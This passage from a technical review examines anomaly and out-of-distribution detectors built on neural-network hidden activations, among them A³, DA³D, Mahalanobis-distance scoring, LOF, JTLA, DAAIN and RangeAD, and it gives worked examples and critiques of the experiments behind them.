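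| Normal data | Labelled anomalies | Anomalies in the test | A³ | Reconstruction error | DevNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–5 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Digits 4–9 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Digits 0–5 | 6, 7 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| NSL-KDD traffic | Break-ins | Break-ins, flooding, scans | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| IDS2018 traffic | Four attack types | The same four | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
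| Card payments | Fraud | Fraud | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| All digits | Letters A–E | Letters A–E, V–Z | 0.96 | – | 0.98 |

A³'s advantage over reconstruction error comes mostly from the digit experiments. Its AUROC was higher by an average of 0.34 in the four digit experiments that allow the comparison, but by only 0.03 in the nine experiments on payments and network traffic. In one digit experiment, reconstruction error did worse than random guessing. The anomalies there included 1s, which an autoencoder can probably reconstruct with little error because they contain so little ink. The researchers also chose some training settings by a search on MNIST, which may have favoured A³ on the digits.

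On the card payments, A³ and reconstruction error have almost the same AUROC, but A³'s average precision is 0.78 and reconstruction error's is 0.52. When anomalies are this rare, average precision depends mainly on the highest-ranked inputs, so a fraud team working down the ranked list would spend less time on false alarms with A³. However, DevNet's average precision is 0.76, so the labels may explain most of this gain.

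As in the first preprint, A³ used labels that reconstruction error did not, which confounds the comparison between them. DevNet also used labels, so it is the fairer comparison. A³'s AUROC was higher than DevNet's in ten experiments, equal in five and lower in two, with an average lead of 0.01. Its largest lead was 0.06, when the test included the unseen digits 8 and 9.

### What the labels and the noise contributed

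For his thesis, Sperl reran the experiments with and without the noise. All versions of A³ and DevNet in this comparison had 100 labelled anomalies. The table averages his AUROC values separately over the seven experiments in which the alarm network had labelled examples of the test anomalies' types and the six that added new types.

| Detector | Known types | Known and new types |
|---|---|---|
| A³ without noise | 0.94 | 0.85 |
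| A³ with noise | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| DevNet | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Without the noise, A³ did worse than DevNet when new types of anomaly appeared, and hardly better than reconstruction error. The noise helped most on the NSL-KDD traffic where break-ins were the only labelled anomalies, raising the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.94. This fits the example with a single number, in which an alarm network without noise learns to recognise only the anomalies it has seen.

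So A³'s lead over DevNet on new types of anomaly depended on the noise. DevNet's training data had no noise, but noise could be added to it too, and DevNet might then have caught up.

The normal digits were 0–5, the labelled anomalies were 6 and 7, and the test included 8s and 9s. Using all 11,576 available labelled images instead of 100 raised the AUROC only from 0.88 to 0.93.

Sperl and colleagues also tried to do without any labels by replacing the random number generator with a variational autoencoder. They encoded a normal digit, added strong noise to the code, and decoded the result to make an artificial anomaly. With 0–5 as the normal digits, the AUROC for detecting 6s and 7s was 0.98, almost as good as with labels. With 4–9 as the normal digits, the AUROC for detecting 0s and 1s was only 0.67, compared with 1.00 using 100 labels. Someone without labelled anomalies could not have known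 which of these cases applied to them. The thesis found nearly the same values in new runs (0.97 and 0.68), so the difference is not just chance in one set of runs.

### Whether the hidden layers were needed

A³'s success may also have little to do with hidden layers, because the alarm network may be recovering the original input from the activations. In the experiments on payments and network traffic, the autoencoder's first hidden layer is slightly wider than its input. The card autoencoder, for example, has 50 neurons in that layer for about 30 input numbers. Such a layer can pass on most of the input in a scrambled form, and the alarm network, which has four hidden layers of its own, can learn to unscramble it. If the ReLU sets more than 20 of the 50 activations to zero, the others are too few to determine the input exactly. Even so, the alarm network could be doing much the same job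 as an ordinary classifier trained on the payment records.

One could test whether using all the layers helps by training the same alarm network three times, with the same labels and noise, on all the layers, a single layer, and the raw input. Neither DLA nor A³ reports such a test. The closest comparison in A³ is with DevNet, which reads the raw input and had the same labels. But DevNet also has a different training objective and no noise, so the small difference in results can't be attributed to the hidden layers.

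The experiments do support the more modest hypothesis that hidden activations contain enough information to detect many anomalies. Even when the target was a digit classifier that had never seen a letter, the alarm network used its activations to separate digits from the letters A–E with an AUROC of 0.99, although DevNet did equally well using the images.

### Making anomalies from normal data

Schulze and colleagues suspected that the simple noise limited A³ to settings with labels. In DA³D, they generated anomalies that look more like real data and gave the alarm network only the activations of an autoencoder's decoder.

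The adversarial autoencoder learns to copy its input and to encode normal data so that the codes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction. These codes cluster around zero, so codes further out should correspond to something abnormal. The decoder turns such a code into an artificial anomaly. For an autoencoder trained on digits, an anomaly might be a shape made of familiar pen strokes in a new arrangement.

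The simple version of DA³D draws codes at random from a wider bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2. The full version trains another network, the generator, to produce codes that are far from those of normal data and that yield anomalies with low scores from the alarm network. This makes the generated anomalies harder to detect over time. The alarm network improves along with the generator and learns to flag both the generated anomalies and the plain noise of A³.

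Schulze and colleagues tested both versions on ten data sets without any labelled anomalies. They also included A³ with only its noise, and GANomaly, which had the highest average of the six detectors from other groups. The table gives AUROC values. In the contaminated runs, 1% of the supposedly normal training data were anomalies.

| Data | DA³D | DA³D with random codes | A³ | GANomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
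| Average of ten, clean | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Average of ten, contaminated | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| MNIST, clean | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST, contaminated | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

On MNIST, reading the hidden activations was not enough for A³ to detect anomalies without useful examples of them. Without labels, its AUROC was 0.42 when 0–4 were the normal digits and 5–9 the anomalies. It therefore tended to rate unfamiliar digits as more normal than familiar ones. With 100 labels, it had scored at least 0.88 in every MNIST experiment, although those experiments divided the digits differently.

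On clean data, DA³D beat A³ on all ten data sets. On MNIST, however, it scored only 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.10 over six runs, and GANomaly did better. DA³D lost most of its lead when the training data was contaminated with unnoticed anomalies. The drop was steep on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, where some anomalies closely resemble normal items, as shirts resemble T-shirts. Schulze and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder gives the unnoticed anomalies codes close to those of normal data. The generator produces no samples in that region, so the alarm network gets no counterexamples there.

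The generator itself added little, since random codes did almost as well on average and equally well with contaminated data. Schulze and colleagues suggest that normal codes may be so sparse in a space of many dimensions that random codes rarely land among them. A calculation supports this for larger codes. If normal codes follow the bell curve exactly, about 2% of random codes with 16 components fall within the radius that contains 95% of normal codes, compared with 53% of those with two components. But sparseness can't be the whole explanation, because two of the ten data sets had two-component codes, and there too the random codes were about as good as the generator (0.93 against 0.95, and 0.86 against 0.84).

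The random codes also raise a question about what the alarm network learns. Let r be the length of a code with d components. If normal codes follow the standard bell curve and the artificial anomalies follow the wider one, then the log of the ratio between the two densities is

ln(p_anomaly / p_normal) = 3r²/8 − d ln 2

The best possible detector for telling the two apart therefore needs only r, the code's distance from zero. For 16 components, and with equal numbers of both kinds, it would flag every code with r above 5.4. A typical normal code has an r of about 4. An alarm network that reads all the decoder's activations may thus end up computing something close to r. Real codes don't follow the bell curve exactly, and the alarm network also trains on noise inputs, so it could learn more than this. But Schulze and colleagues didn't compare it with a detector that uses r alone, so the benefit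 of reading the decoder's layers is unknown.

### Training both networks together

The most substantial redesign is in *End-to-End Convolutional Activation Anomaly Analysis for Anomaly Detection* (Kozłowski, Ponikowski and colleagues, 2024), from Samsung's research institute in Poland. It keeps the separate target and alarm networks but makes both convolutional. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters across an image and produce a grid of activations for each filter. These grids get smaller towards the middle of an autoencoder, so the method shrinks them all to the smallest size and stacks them. The alarm network then processes the stack like an image with many colour channels. For data without spatial structure, such as bank records, an extra layer first learns to arrange the features in a useful order.

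They also stopped freezing the target network. Both networks train at the same time, on the combined loss

reconstruction error + γ · ℓ(y, ŷ)

where γ sets the weight of the alarm network's errors. For labelled anomalies they set the reconstruction error to zero, so the autoencoder never learns to copy them. The labels still influence it through the second term, which changes what the experiment can show. In A³, the target network had learned only from normal data, and the question was whether anomalies would disturb it in a recognisable way. Here the labels shape the target network's activations too, and the whole system resembles a single classifier with copying as a side task.

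On images, each experiment treated one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The new method's average AUROC was 0.999 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. Deep SVDD averaged 0.65 on CIFAR-10, but it learns from normal data only. The new method trained on labelled examples of the anomalies, so the labels confound this comparison, as they did in A³.

The results on tabular data are more informative because Kozłowski and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural-network classifier on the same task. They don't describe it in detail, but its inputs are presumably the raw features. The table gives the AUROC on the seven data sets, with γ = 10 for the new method.

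| Data | Ordinary classifier | A³ | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.938 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| Web connections | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Port scans | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Celebrity attributes | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.966 |
| Census incomes | 0.926 | 0.912 | 0.918 |
| Bank marketing | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Thyroid disease | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

A³'s average lead over the ordinary classifier is 0.007. Most of that comes from card fraud and thyroid disease, and the ordinary classifier was better on the census data. The card data contain only 492 frauds, about a tenth of them in the test set, and A³'s result there varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.016. Joint training gave results within 0.006 of A³'s on all these data sets. When plenty of labelled anomalies are available, learning from another network's activations therefore seems to offer a small advantage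 at best over learning from the input directly.

The case for activation analysis is stronger if it can work without labels, so some later detectors have dropped the alarm network. RangeAD, for example, keeps the fixed target network and compares each neuron's activation with its range on normal data.

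## Experiments with distances and normal ranges

Researchers who have a trusted set of inputs but no examples of anomalies can describe what normal activations look like and measure how far a new input's activations depart from that description. The description may be a mean and covariance matrix, a stored collection of normal activations, a probability density, or a lower and upper limit for each neuron.

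### A distance for every layer

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied the Mahalanobis distance to many layers of an image classifier. They ran the training images through the classifier and averaged each grid of activations to one number. At every layer, they fitted a mean for each class and a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and scored a new image by its squared distance from the nearest class mean. The overall score is a weighted sum of the layers' scores.

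Lee and colleagues' method flagged 90.9% of images from LSUN, a set of scene photographs, when CIFAR-100 photographs were the normal data and the threshold accepted 95% of them. ODIN, a score computed from the network's output, flagged 45.6%. However, Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights by training a small classifier on validation data, which *Igeood* (2022) notes contains both normal and out-of-distribution examples.

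Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, did without anomalies altogether. They wanted to detect synthetic speech using only genuine recordings and WavLM, a network pretrained on large amounts of speech. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run 2,580 genuine recordings through WavLM and average the activations of layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 over time. Each recording gives four vectors of 768 numbers.
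2. For each layer, rescale the activations and compute their mean and covariance matrix.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance D of each genuine recording at each layer, and note the median m and the spread s of these distances.
4. For a new recording, convert its distance at each layer to (D − m)/s and average the four results.
5. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores of other genuine recordings.

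The conversion in step 4 matters because distances at different layers have different scales. Suppose a recording has distances of 30 and 12 at two layers. Genuine recordings have a median distance of 27 and a spread of 2 at the first layer, and a median of 10 and a spread of 0.5 at the second. The converted distances are 1.5 and 4, so the recording is much more unusual at the second layer, although its raw distance is larger at the first. *TrustMix* (2026) simply averages the distances from each block of a network.

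Niekurzak and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 8.5% on test recordings from the same collection, meaning that at one threshold it missed 8.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the genuine recordings. This was close to the 7.9% of a classifier trained on labelled fakes. With false alarms limited to 1%, the detector caught 69% of the fakes and the classifier 79%.

On a later collection with different speech synthesisers, source material and audio compression, the detector's equal error rate rose to 22.1%, compared with 14.9% for the classifier. The new conditions also changed the scores of genuine speech. Recalculating the threshold from unlabelled new recordings did not help, because the scores no longer separated genuine from fake speech well enough.

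### What a covariance matrix costs

An estimated covariance matrix has no inverse if the trusted set is too small. With 60 inputs and 768 activations, for example, the estimated variance is zero in at least 709 directions. Researchers often use a pseudo-inverse instead, which ignores those directions, so an anomaly that deviates only along them gets a distance of zero.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much worse detection gets when the covariance is estimated from few examples. They trained a language model to recognise what chatbot users want, with only five examples of each kind of request (60 in all), and used its last hidden layer to detect requests of other kinds. The AUROC was 0.85 when they estimated the covariance from those 60 examples, and 0.99 when they used the same model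 but estimated the covariance from 30,000. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix Σ with a simpler one:

Σ′ = (1 − α)Σ + αv̄I

Here v̄ is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. If v̄ is 1 and α is 0.1, a direction with an estimated variance of 0 gets a variance of 0.1, and one with a variance of 4 gets 3.7. The matrix then has an inverse, and the distance takes every direction into account. But like the constant λ discussed earlier, shrinkage makes the distance less sensitive to small deviations in directions where normal data really does vary little.

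With five examples of each kind of request, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. Keeping only each activation's variance and setting all correlations to zero worked almost as well. With so few examples, the estimated correlations seem to have been mostly noise. On another dataset, where Talur and colleagues had 1,500 examples, the ordinary and shrunken estimates both reached 0.96.

Niekurzak and colleagues also tried reducing the activations first, keeping only the 128 directions along which genuine speech varied most, but this raised the equal error rate from 8.5% to 12.4%. The discarded directions evidently helped to detect fakes, which fits the earlier finding that anomalies can stand out in directions where normal activations hardly vary.

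### Comparing a point with its neighbours

A mean and covariance describe a single cloud of points, so they can mislead when normal activations form several clusters. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, instead measures how much sparser the area around a point is than the areas around its neighbours.

To compute it, choose a number k and find the k trusted points closest to the new point p. For each neighbour o, take the distance from p to o, or the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour if that is larger. This adjustment stops tiny distances from producing extreme results. The local density of p is 1 divided by the average of these k values. Then

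LOF(p) = average local density of p's neighbours / local density of p

A value near 1 is ordinary, and a much larger value indicates an outlier.

For example, suppose the trusted set has a tight cluster at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and a loose cluster at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and k is 2.

| New point | Distance to nearest trusted point | Mahalanobis distance from the mean | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
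| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 6.1 | 3.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The point 6.1 is exactly at the mean, so the Mahalanobis distance rates it as perfectly normal, even though no trusted point is near it. LOF flags 6.1 as anomalous. It also rates 0.9 as more unusual than 15, because a gap of 0.5 is large for the tight cluster, while a gap of 1 is normal for the loose one.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) applies LOF to each layer of a language model separately. This requires storing the activations of the whole trusted set and searching them for every new input. Neighbour-based scores also depend on how the distance weights directions with different variances. In the speech experiments on the 128 retained directions, a simpler score than LOF, the distance to the five nearest genuine recordings, had an equal error rate of 21.4%, compared with 12.4%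 for the Mahalanobis distance. That comparison didn't include LOF.

### Testing each layer and combining the results

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) noticed in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* that many detectors follow the same plan. The detectors compute a measure of unusualness at each layer, put the measures on a common scale, combine them and apply a threshold. Researchers can therefore vary one stage at a time.

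In their own version, JTLA, the measure at each layer depends on the classes of an input's k nearest neighbours. Suppose that when a classifier predicts "cat" for a normal image, on average 90% of the image's neighbours at some layer are cats and 10% are dogs. If kᵢ neighbours belong to class i and πᵢ is the usual share of that class, the measure is

T = Σ kᵢ ln(kᵢ / (kπᵢ))

T is 0 when an image's ten nearest neighbours are nine cats and one dog, and 5.1 when they are five of each. An image far from all the normal data could still have ten cats as its nearest neighbours, and its T would be only 1.1. The framework is modular, so a measure that uses distances could replace this one.

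JTLA next converts T to a p-value, the share of normal inputs with the same predicted class whose T is at least as large. It combines the layers' p-values by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. If three independent layers each have a p-value of 0.05, the combined p-value is 0.006. But if the three layers are near-copies of each other, the correct value is still about 0.05, and using 0.006 would cause too many false alarms. Raghuram and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold from the scores of normal inputs. Correlated layers may still have too much influence on how inputs are ranked.

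Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, but in practice their dependence mattered less than one might expect. Raghuram and colleagues tested two alternatives, one designed for dependent p-values and one that estimates how unusual the combination of all the layers' measures is. Fisher's method had the highest average precision in all four tests on adversarial examples. In the hardest test it scored 0.738, while the alternatives scored 0.730 and 0.716. Adding p-values for every pair of layers changed its result by less than 0.003. The researchers suspect that estimating the full combination requires more normal examples than the 500 to 5,000 per class they had.

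For adversarial examples, JTLA also compares the p-value for the predicted class with the highest p-value for any other class, because an altered picture of a cat that the network classifies as a dog may have unusual activations for a dog but ordinary ones for a cat. It had a higher average precision than five earlier detectors in almost all of the adversarial tests. On OOD images, it beat two detectors that, like JTLA, were trained without anomalies. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues did better than JTLA on these images, but it was trained on OOD images, although from different classes than those in the test.

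### Sampling activations and fitting a density

The detectors described so far score each layer separately before combining the results. In *DAAIN*, von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues (2021) modelled activations from different layers together. Their target network labels each pixel of a street scene as road, person or another category. It produces far too many activations to model, so they enlarged every grid of activations to the size of the image, stacked the grids into a block, and picked random locations in it that were at least a minimum distance apart. This left 262 or 1,784 activations, depending on the minimum distance. They used the same locations for every image. An attacker who doesn't know these locations will find it harder to evade the detector.

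To these activations they fitted a normalizing flow, an invertible network that learns to turn normal data x into codes z that follow a standard bell curve. The density of x is

p(x) = p(z) · |det(∂z/∂x)|

where the last factor corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space around x. With a single activation that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5, the flow only has to double it. Then z = 2x, and the correction factor is 2.

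The flow did not give anomalies the low density they should have in theory, so von Baußnern and colleagues scored the codes instead. For each component of the code, they made a histogram of its values on normal images. A new image's score was the sum of the negative logarithms of the histogram heights at its values. Averaged over eight kinds of altered image, this score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the codes' distance from zero and 0.57 for their Mahalanobis distance.

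DAAIN detected fog and upside-down images perfectly (AUROC of 1.00), frost fairly well (0.85) and colour changes poorly (0.67). On the four adversarial attacks it scored 0.85, 0.57, 0.57 and 0.52. These figures are optimistic, because each comes from whichever configuration worked best on that kind of image. The best single configuration averaged 0.75, and at the threshold that caught 95% of altered images, it also flagged 58% of normal ones. Von Baußnern and colleagues acknowledge that so many false alarms might rule out direct use.

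The comparison with the top class probability also needs correcting. That baseline had an AUROC of 0.00 on frost, which means it separated frosted from normal images perfectly but in the wrong direction. The researchers seem to have treated a high probability as a sign of an anomaly, the opposite of the convention. With the score reversed, the baseline would have beaten DAAIN on frost and on one of the attacks, but not on the other six kinds of image.

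### RangeAD

In *RangeAD*, Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) replaced the density with a much simpler description. In their setting, which they call "on-model" anomaly detection, the detector uses what a network already computes for another task, such as classification, instead of running a separate model.

After training the classifier, they run normal data through it and record a range for each neuron, from the σ quantile of its activations to the 1 − σ quantile. With σ = 1%, the range leaves out the lowest and highest 1% of values. The anomaly score of a new input is the number of neurons whose activations fall outside their ranges. This score closely resembles neuron boundary coverage, the software-testing measure described earlier, applied to a single input.

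An example with five neurons:

| Neuron | Normal range | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 | **0.9** |
| 2 | 0.0 to 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 to 0.5 | **0.6** | **−4.0** |
| 4 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 2.2 | **0.7** |
| 5 | −2.0 to −0.1 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Neurons outside | | 1 | 3 |

With a threshold of two neurons, only input B raises an alarm. With σ = 1%, each neuron falls outside its range for about 2% of normal inputs, so if the detector reads 2,000 neurons, an average of 40 will be outside their ranges even when the input is normal. Hinkamp and colleagues suggest a threshold such as 10% of the neurons, which would be 200 here.

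#### Tests on tables of data

The main experiment used 12 tabular datasets, each with at least 30 features and several normal classes. For each one, Hinkamp and colleagues trained small classifiers with 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons per hidden layer. They kept only datasets on which the classifiers were at least 70% accurate, so the results may not carry over to harder tasks.

RangeAD's mean AUROC was at least 0.79 at every size, compared with 0.76 for the best of 18 competitors, an autoencoder. RangeAD scored the test data in about 2 milliseconds. The fastest competitor took 3.7 milliseconds, and the autoencoder took roughly 100 times as long as RangeAD. These times exclude the classifier's own computation, which is fair if the classifier has to run anyway but not if it would run only to detect anomalies.

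RangeAD used only the first two hidden layers in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about the value of using all of a deep network's layers. It used the activations before the ReLU, which keep information that the ReLU discards. In the toy network from the first section, the inputs (1, 2) and (−10, 13) have identical activations after the ReLU, but before it the first neuron's values are −1 and −23.

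RangeAD was better than almost all competitors, on average, even when the classifier had random weights and no training. Training the classifier on class labels improved RangeAD further. A neuron in the first layer of an untrained network computes a random weighted sum of the input features, so much of the method's success must come from checking the ranges of many such sums. HBOS, one of the weaker competitors, uses a histogram for each raw feature, so checking sums of features seems to work better than checking the features one by one.

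#### Tests on images and sounds

For images, Hinkamp and colleagues tested a Swin transformer, an image network trained on ImageNet, and took the normal ranges from 100,000 ImageNet pictures. The normal test images came from ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, and the anomalies were astronomy images and optical illusions involving animals. In a separate test on city sounds, the anomalies were gunshots.

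The competitors were an autoencoder, Deep SVDD and an isolation forest. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal data close to a single point. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags inputs that it isolates after only a few splits. The table gives AUROC values with σ = 1%. RangeAD used activations either from inside the transformer's blocks (17,664 neurons) or only from the end of each block (4,416 neurons).

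| Anomalies | RangeAD, inside blocks | RangeAD, after blocks | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy images | 0.963 | 0.909 | 0.498 | 0.186 | 0.676 |
| Optical illusions | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.883 |
| Both | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.660 | 0.427 | 0.683 |
| Gunshots | 0.880 | – | 0.694 | 0.800 | 0.793 |

The isolation forest was slightly better on the illusions but no better than chance on the astronomy images. The autoencoder scored most astronomy images as more normal than ordinary photographs, probably because large dark areas are easy to copy. The autoencoder and Deep SVDD were also trained on only 10,000 of the 100,000 pictures because of memory limits.

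None of these competing methods used the Swin transformer's activations. A more informative test would have applied the Mahalanobis distance, or the top class probability, to the same network. Without that comparison, the image results show that a good pretrained network's activations are useful, but not that counting neurons is a good way to use them.

#### Which neurons and which limits

On astronomy images, reading activations inside the blocks worked better than reading them after the blocks, but on illusions the difference was at most 0.003. Narrowing σ from 1% to 0.1% raised the AUROC on gunshots from 0.88 to 0.91 and changed the image results by 0.005 or less.

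On the tabular data, Hinkamp and colleagues also tried limits at or beyond the most extreme normal values. This gave the fewest false alarms, but the AUROC was 0.76 at most, compared with almost 0.80 for quantiles. With such limits, a single unnoticed anomaly in the trusted set can also stretch a neuron's range. With σ = 1%, stretching it would require anomalies in about 1% of the data, all extreme in the same direction.

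As the hidden layers grew from 10 to 3,000 neurons, the AUROC rose steeply at first, peaked at 750 neurons and then fell slightly, while the classifier's accuracy kept improving.

### Unusual combinations of normal values

RangeAD counts the neurons outside their normal ranges, but doesn't measure how far outside they are. In the five-neuron example, neuron 3 adds one to the score whether its activation is 0.6 or −4.0. The score also doesn't account for unusual combinations of activations. For the two correlated neurons in the first section, the point (2, −2) was much more anomalous than (2, 2), but if both neurons have normal ranges of −2.3 to 2.3, RangeAD gives both points a score of 0.

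Anomalies of this kind occur in practice. *EfficientAD* (2024), a detector for industrial inspection, has to detect "logical anomalies", in which every part of an image looks normal but the combination is invalid, such as objects in the wrong order. Von Baußnern and colleagues saw something similar inside their street-scene network. When they altered an image, some pairs of neurons that were usually active together no longer were, and other pairs became active together.

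RangeAD can catch some unusual combinations indirectly, because neurons in later layers combine earlier ones. If a neuron computes the difference between the two correlated activations, its value is 0 for (2, 2) and 4 for (2, −2). Normal differences have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so 4 is far outside the normal range. But this works only if the network contains such a neuron, and it doesn't work for combinations in the last layer the detector reads, because the detector reads no neurons after that layer.

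Raghuram and colleagues describe a detector by Sastry and Oore that checks pairs of activations directly by recording the lowest and highest normal values of their products. The two points have products of 4 and −4, and −4 is very unusual because the two neurons normally rise and fall together.

Checking pairs of neurons requires estimating far more values than checking each neuron's range. RangeAD needs two limits per neuron, or 35,328 values for the 17,664 neurons it read in the Swin transformer. A single covariance matrix for the same neurons has about 156 million distinct entries, more than a thousand for each of the 100,000 pictures that were enough to set the ranges.

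## Experiments that compare many layers with the last one

The detectors in the previous two sections usually differed from their competitors in more than the layers they used, so it is hard to tell whether the extra layers helped. Several studies of OOD detection in images and tabular data test this more directly.

An experiment in which a few well-chosen layers beat the last one doesn't show that all the layers together would, because the remaining layers may add more noise than information. How the researchers chose the layers also matters. A network with 12 layers has 2,047 sets that contain the last layer and at least one other. If researchers try every set on the test anomalies and report the best, some of the gain is luck, and a user who has only normal data can't choose layers this way.

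### One layer at a time

*Mysteries of the Deep* covers seven kinds of pretrained image network, including ordinary classifiers, networks trained on images without labels, and CLIP, which was trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP can classify images without further training. It turns a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", into a vector and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's.

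Normally CLIP does this only with its last layer. The researchers applied the same final projection to the activations of every layer. Let I_ℓ(x) be the resulting vector for image x at layer ℓ, and T_k the vector for class k. The score at that layer is

S_ℓ(x) = max_k exp(cos(I_ℓ(x), T_k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(I_ℓ(x), Tⱼ)/τ)

where cos is the cosine similarity and the temperature τ controls how strongly the score favours the best match. A high score means that the image matches some known class well. At the last layer this is an existing output score called MCM. For ordinary classifiers, the researchers fed each layer's activations into the final classification step and took the top class probability.

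With ImageNet as the normal data, most networks detected OOD images best at the last layer. The few exceptions depended on the network. The third layer of DINOv2, one of the networks trained without labels, had a lower FPR95 than its last layer. But this scoring method favours the last layer, because the final projection was trained only on last-layer activations. An early layer could contain evidence of an anomaly that matching with class names misses.

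*Catalyst* (2026) reports a similar result for a score that doesn't have this problem, because it uses statistics of the activations themselves. These statistics overlapped heavily between normal and OOD images in the first three stages (groups of layers) of a ResNet-50, but overlapped less in the last stage. *Catalyst* suggests this is because early layers respond to edges, textures and patches of colour, which all photographs contain.

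If that is right, early layers should do well when the anomalies have unusual textures or colours. In *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found such cases by attaching a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around normal data, to each of 13 layers of an image classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the fifth layer was best at detecting photographs of house numbers, and the last layer was best at detecting scenes.

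They also mixed five kinds of OOD image, including textures and plain blocks of colour. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the last layer had the highest AUROC, 0.92, followed by the third with 0.90, while the ninth reached only 0.66. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the third layer reached 0.84 and the last only 0.73. The mix contained many simple images, which early layers are good at detecting.

### Early layers and damaged images

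To test covariate shift, where the old labels still apply, Guglielmo and Masana used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and 19 kinds of damage to the images, such as noise, blur and fog. At each layer, with activations aᵢ, they computed the energy

E = −ln Σᵢ exp(aᵢ)

Applied to the class scores, this is a standard output score. In a hidden layer it depends mostly on the largest activations.

The best hidden layer beat the output on all 19 kinds of damage, with an average AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.78. The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.97 for fog, but only from 0.86 to 0.88 for glass blur. Several layers throughout the network did better than the output, and Guglielmo and Masana consider the first layers good candidates for detecting this kind of shift.

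These figures are an upper limit, because the researchers used the OOD images to choose both the best layer and the direction of the score. The direction had to be chosen for each layer because anomalies had higher energy than normal images in some layers and lower energy in others.

Even with this advantage, hidden layers did not always detect anomalies from new classes better than the output did. Across three architectures and four normal datasets, the output had the higher AUROC in eight of 24 comparisons. Six of those eight involved anomalies that closely resembled the normal data. The best layers for detecting such anomalies also tended to be late ones.

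### Averaging the scores of several layers

*Mysteries of the Deep* next combined layers by averaging their scores. For a set C of layers that always includes the last one,

S(x; C) = (1/|C|) Σ_{ℓ∈C} S_ℓ(x)

Combining three to six well-chosen layers gave the largest gains. Adding more tended to introduce redundancy or noise. In two of the networks, including a large version of CLIP, FPR95 rose as the combinations included more layers.

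The paper includes a proposition that averaging the layers' scores separates the mean scores of normal and OOD images by more than any single layer does. This can't be right, because the gap after averaging is the average of the layers' gaps, which is never larger than the largest of them. When averaging helps, it must be because it reduces random variation in the scores.

Suppose the last layer's scores for normal and anomalous images differ by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the gap is 3 standard deviations. The table shows what happens when we average these scores with those of a second layer that has the same standard deviation.

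| Second layer's gap | Correlation between the layers' errors | Gap after averaging, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Only the first case improves on the last layer alone. For an improvement, the second layer has to be fairly good by itself and make different errors from the last layer. This is a simpler version of the trade-off between signal and noise described in the section on why hidden layers might help.

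This explanation fits the differences between networks reasonably well. The smaller versions of CLIP gained the most from averaging. Their layers differed a lot from each other but still tended to agree on the predicted class. In ordinary classifiers the layers were more alike, and the early ones gave nearly the same probability to every class, so averaging changed little. MAE and MoCo v3, which learned without labels, gained moderately. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP, improved less reliably.

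### Choosing layers by entropy

To choose layers without anomalies, the researchers used the following rule:

1. List the candidate sets of up to five layers that include the last one. A network with 12 layers has 562 of them.
2. For each set C, compute the averaged score S(x; C) of many unlabelled normal images.
3. Sort these scores into a histogram, and let p_b be the share of images in bin b.
4. Compute the entropy H(C) = −Σ_b p_b ln p_b.
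5. Use the set with the lowest entropy.

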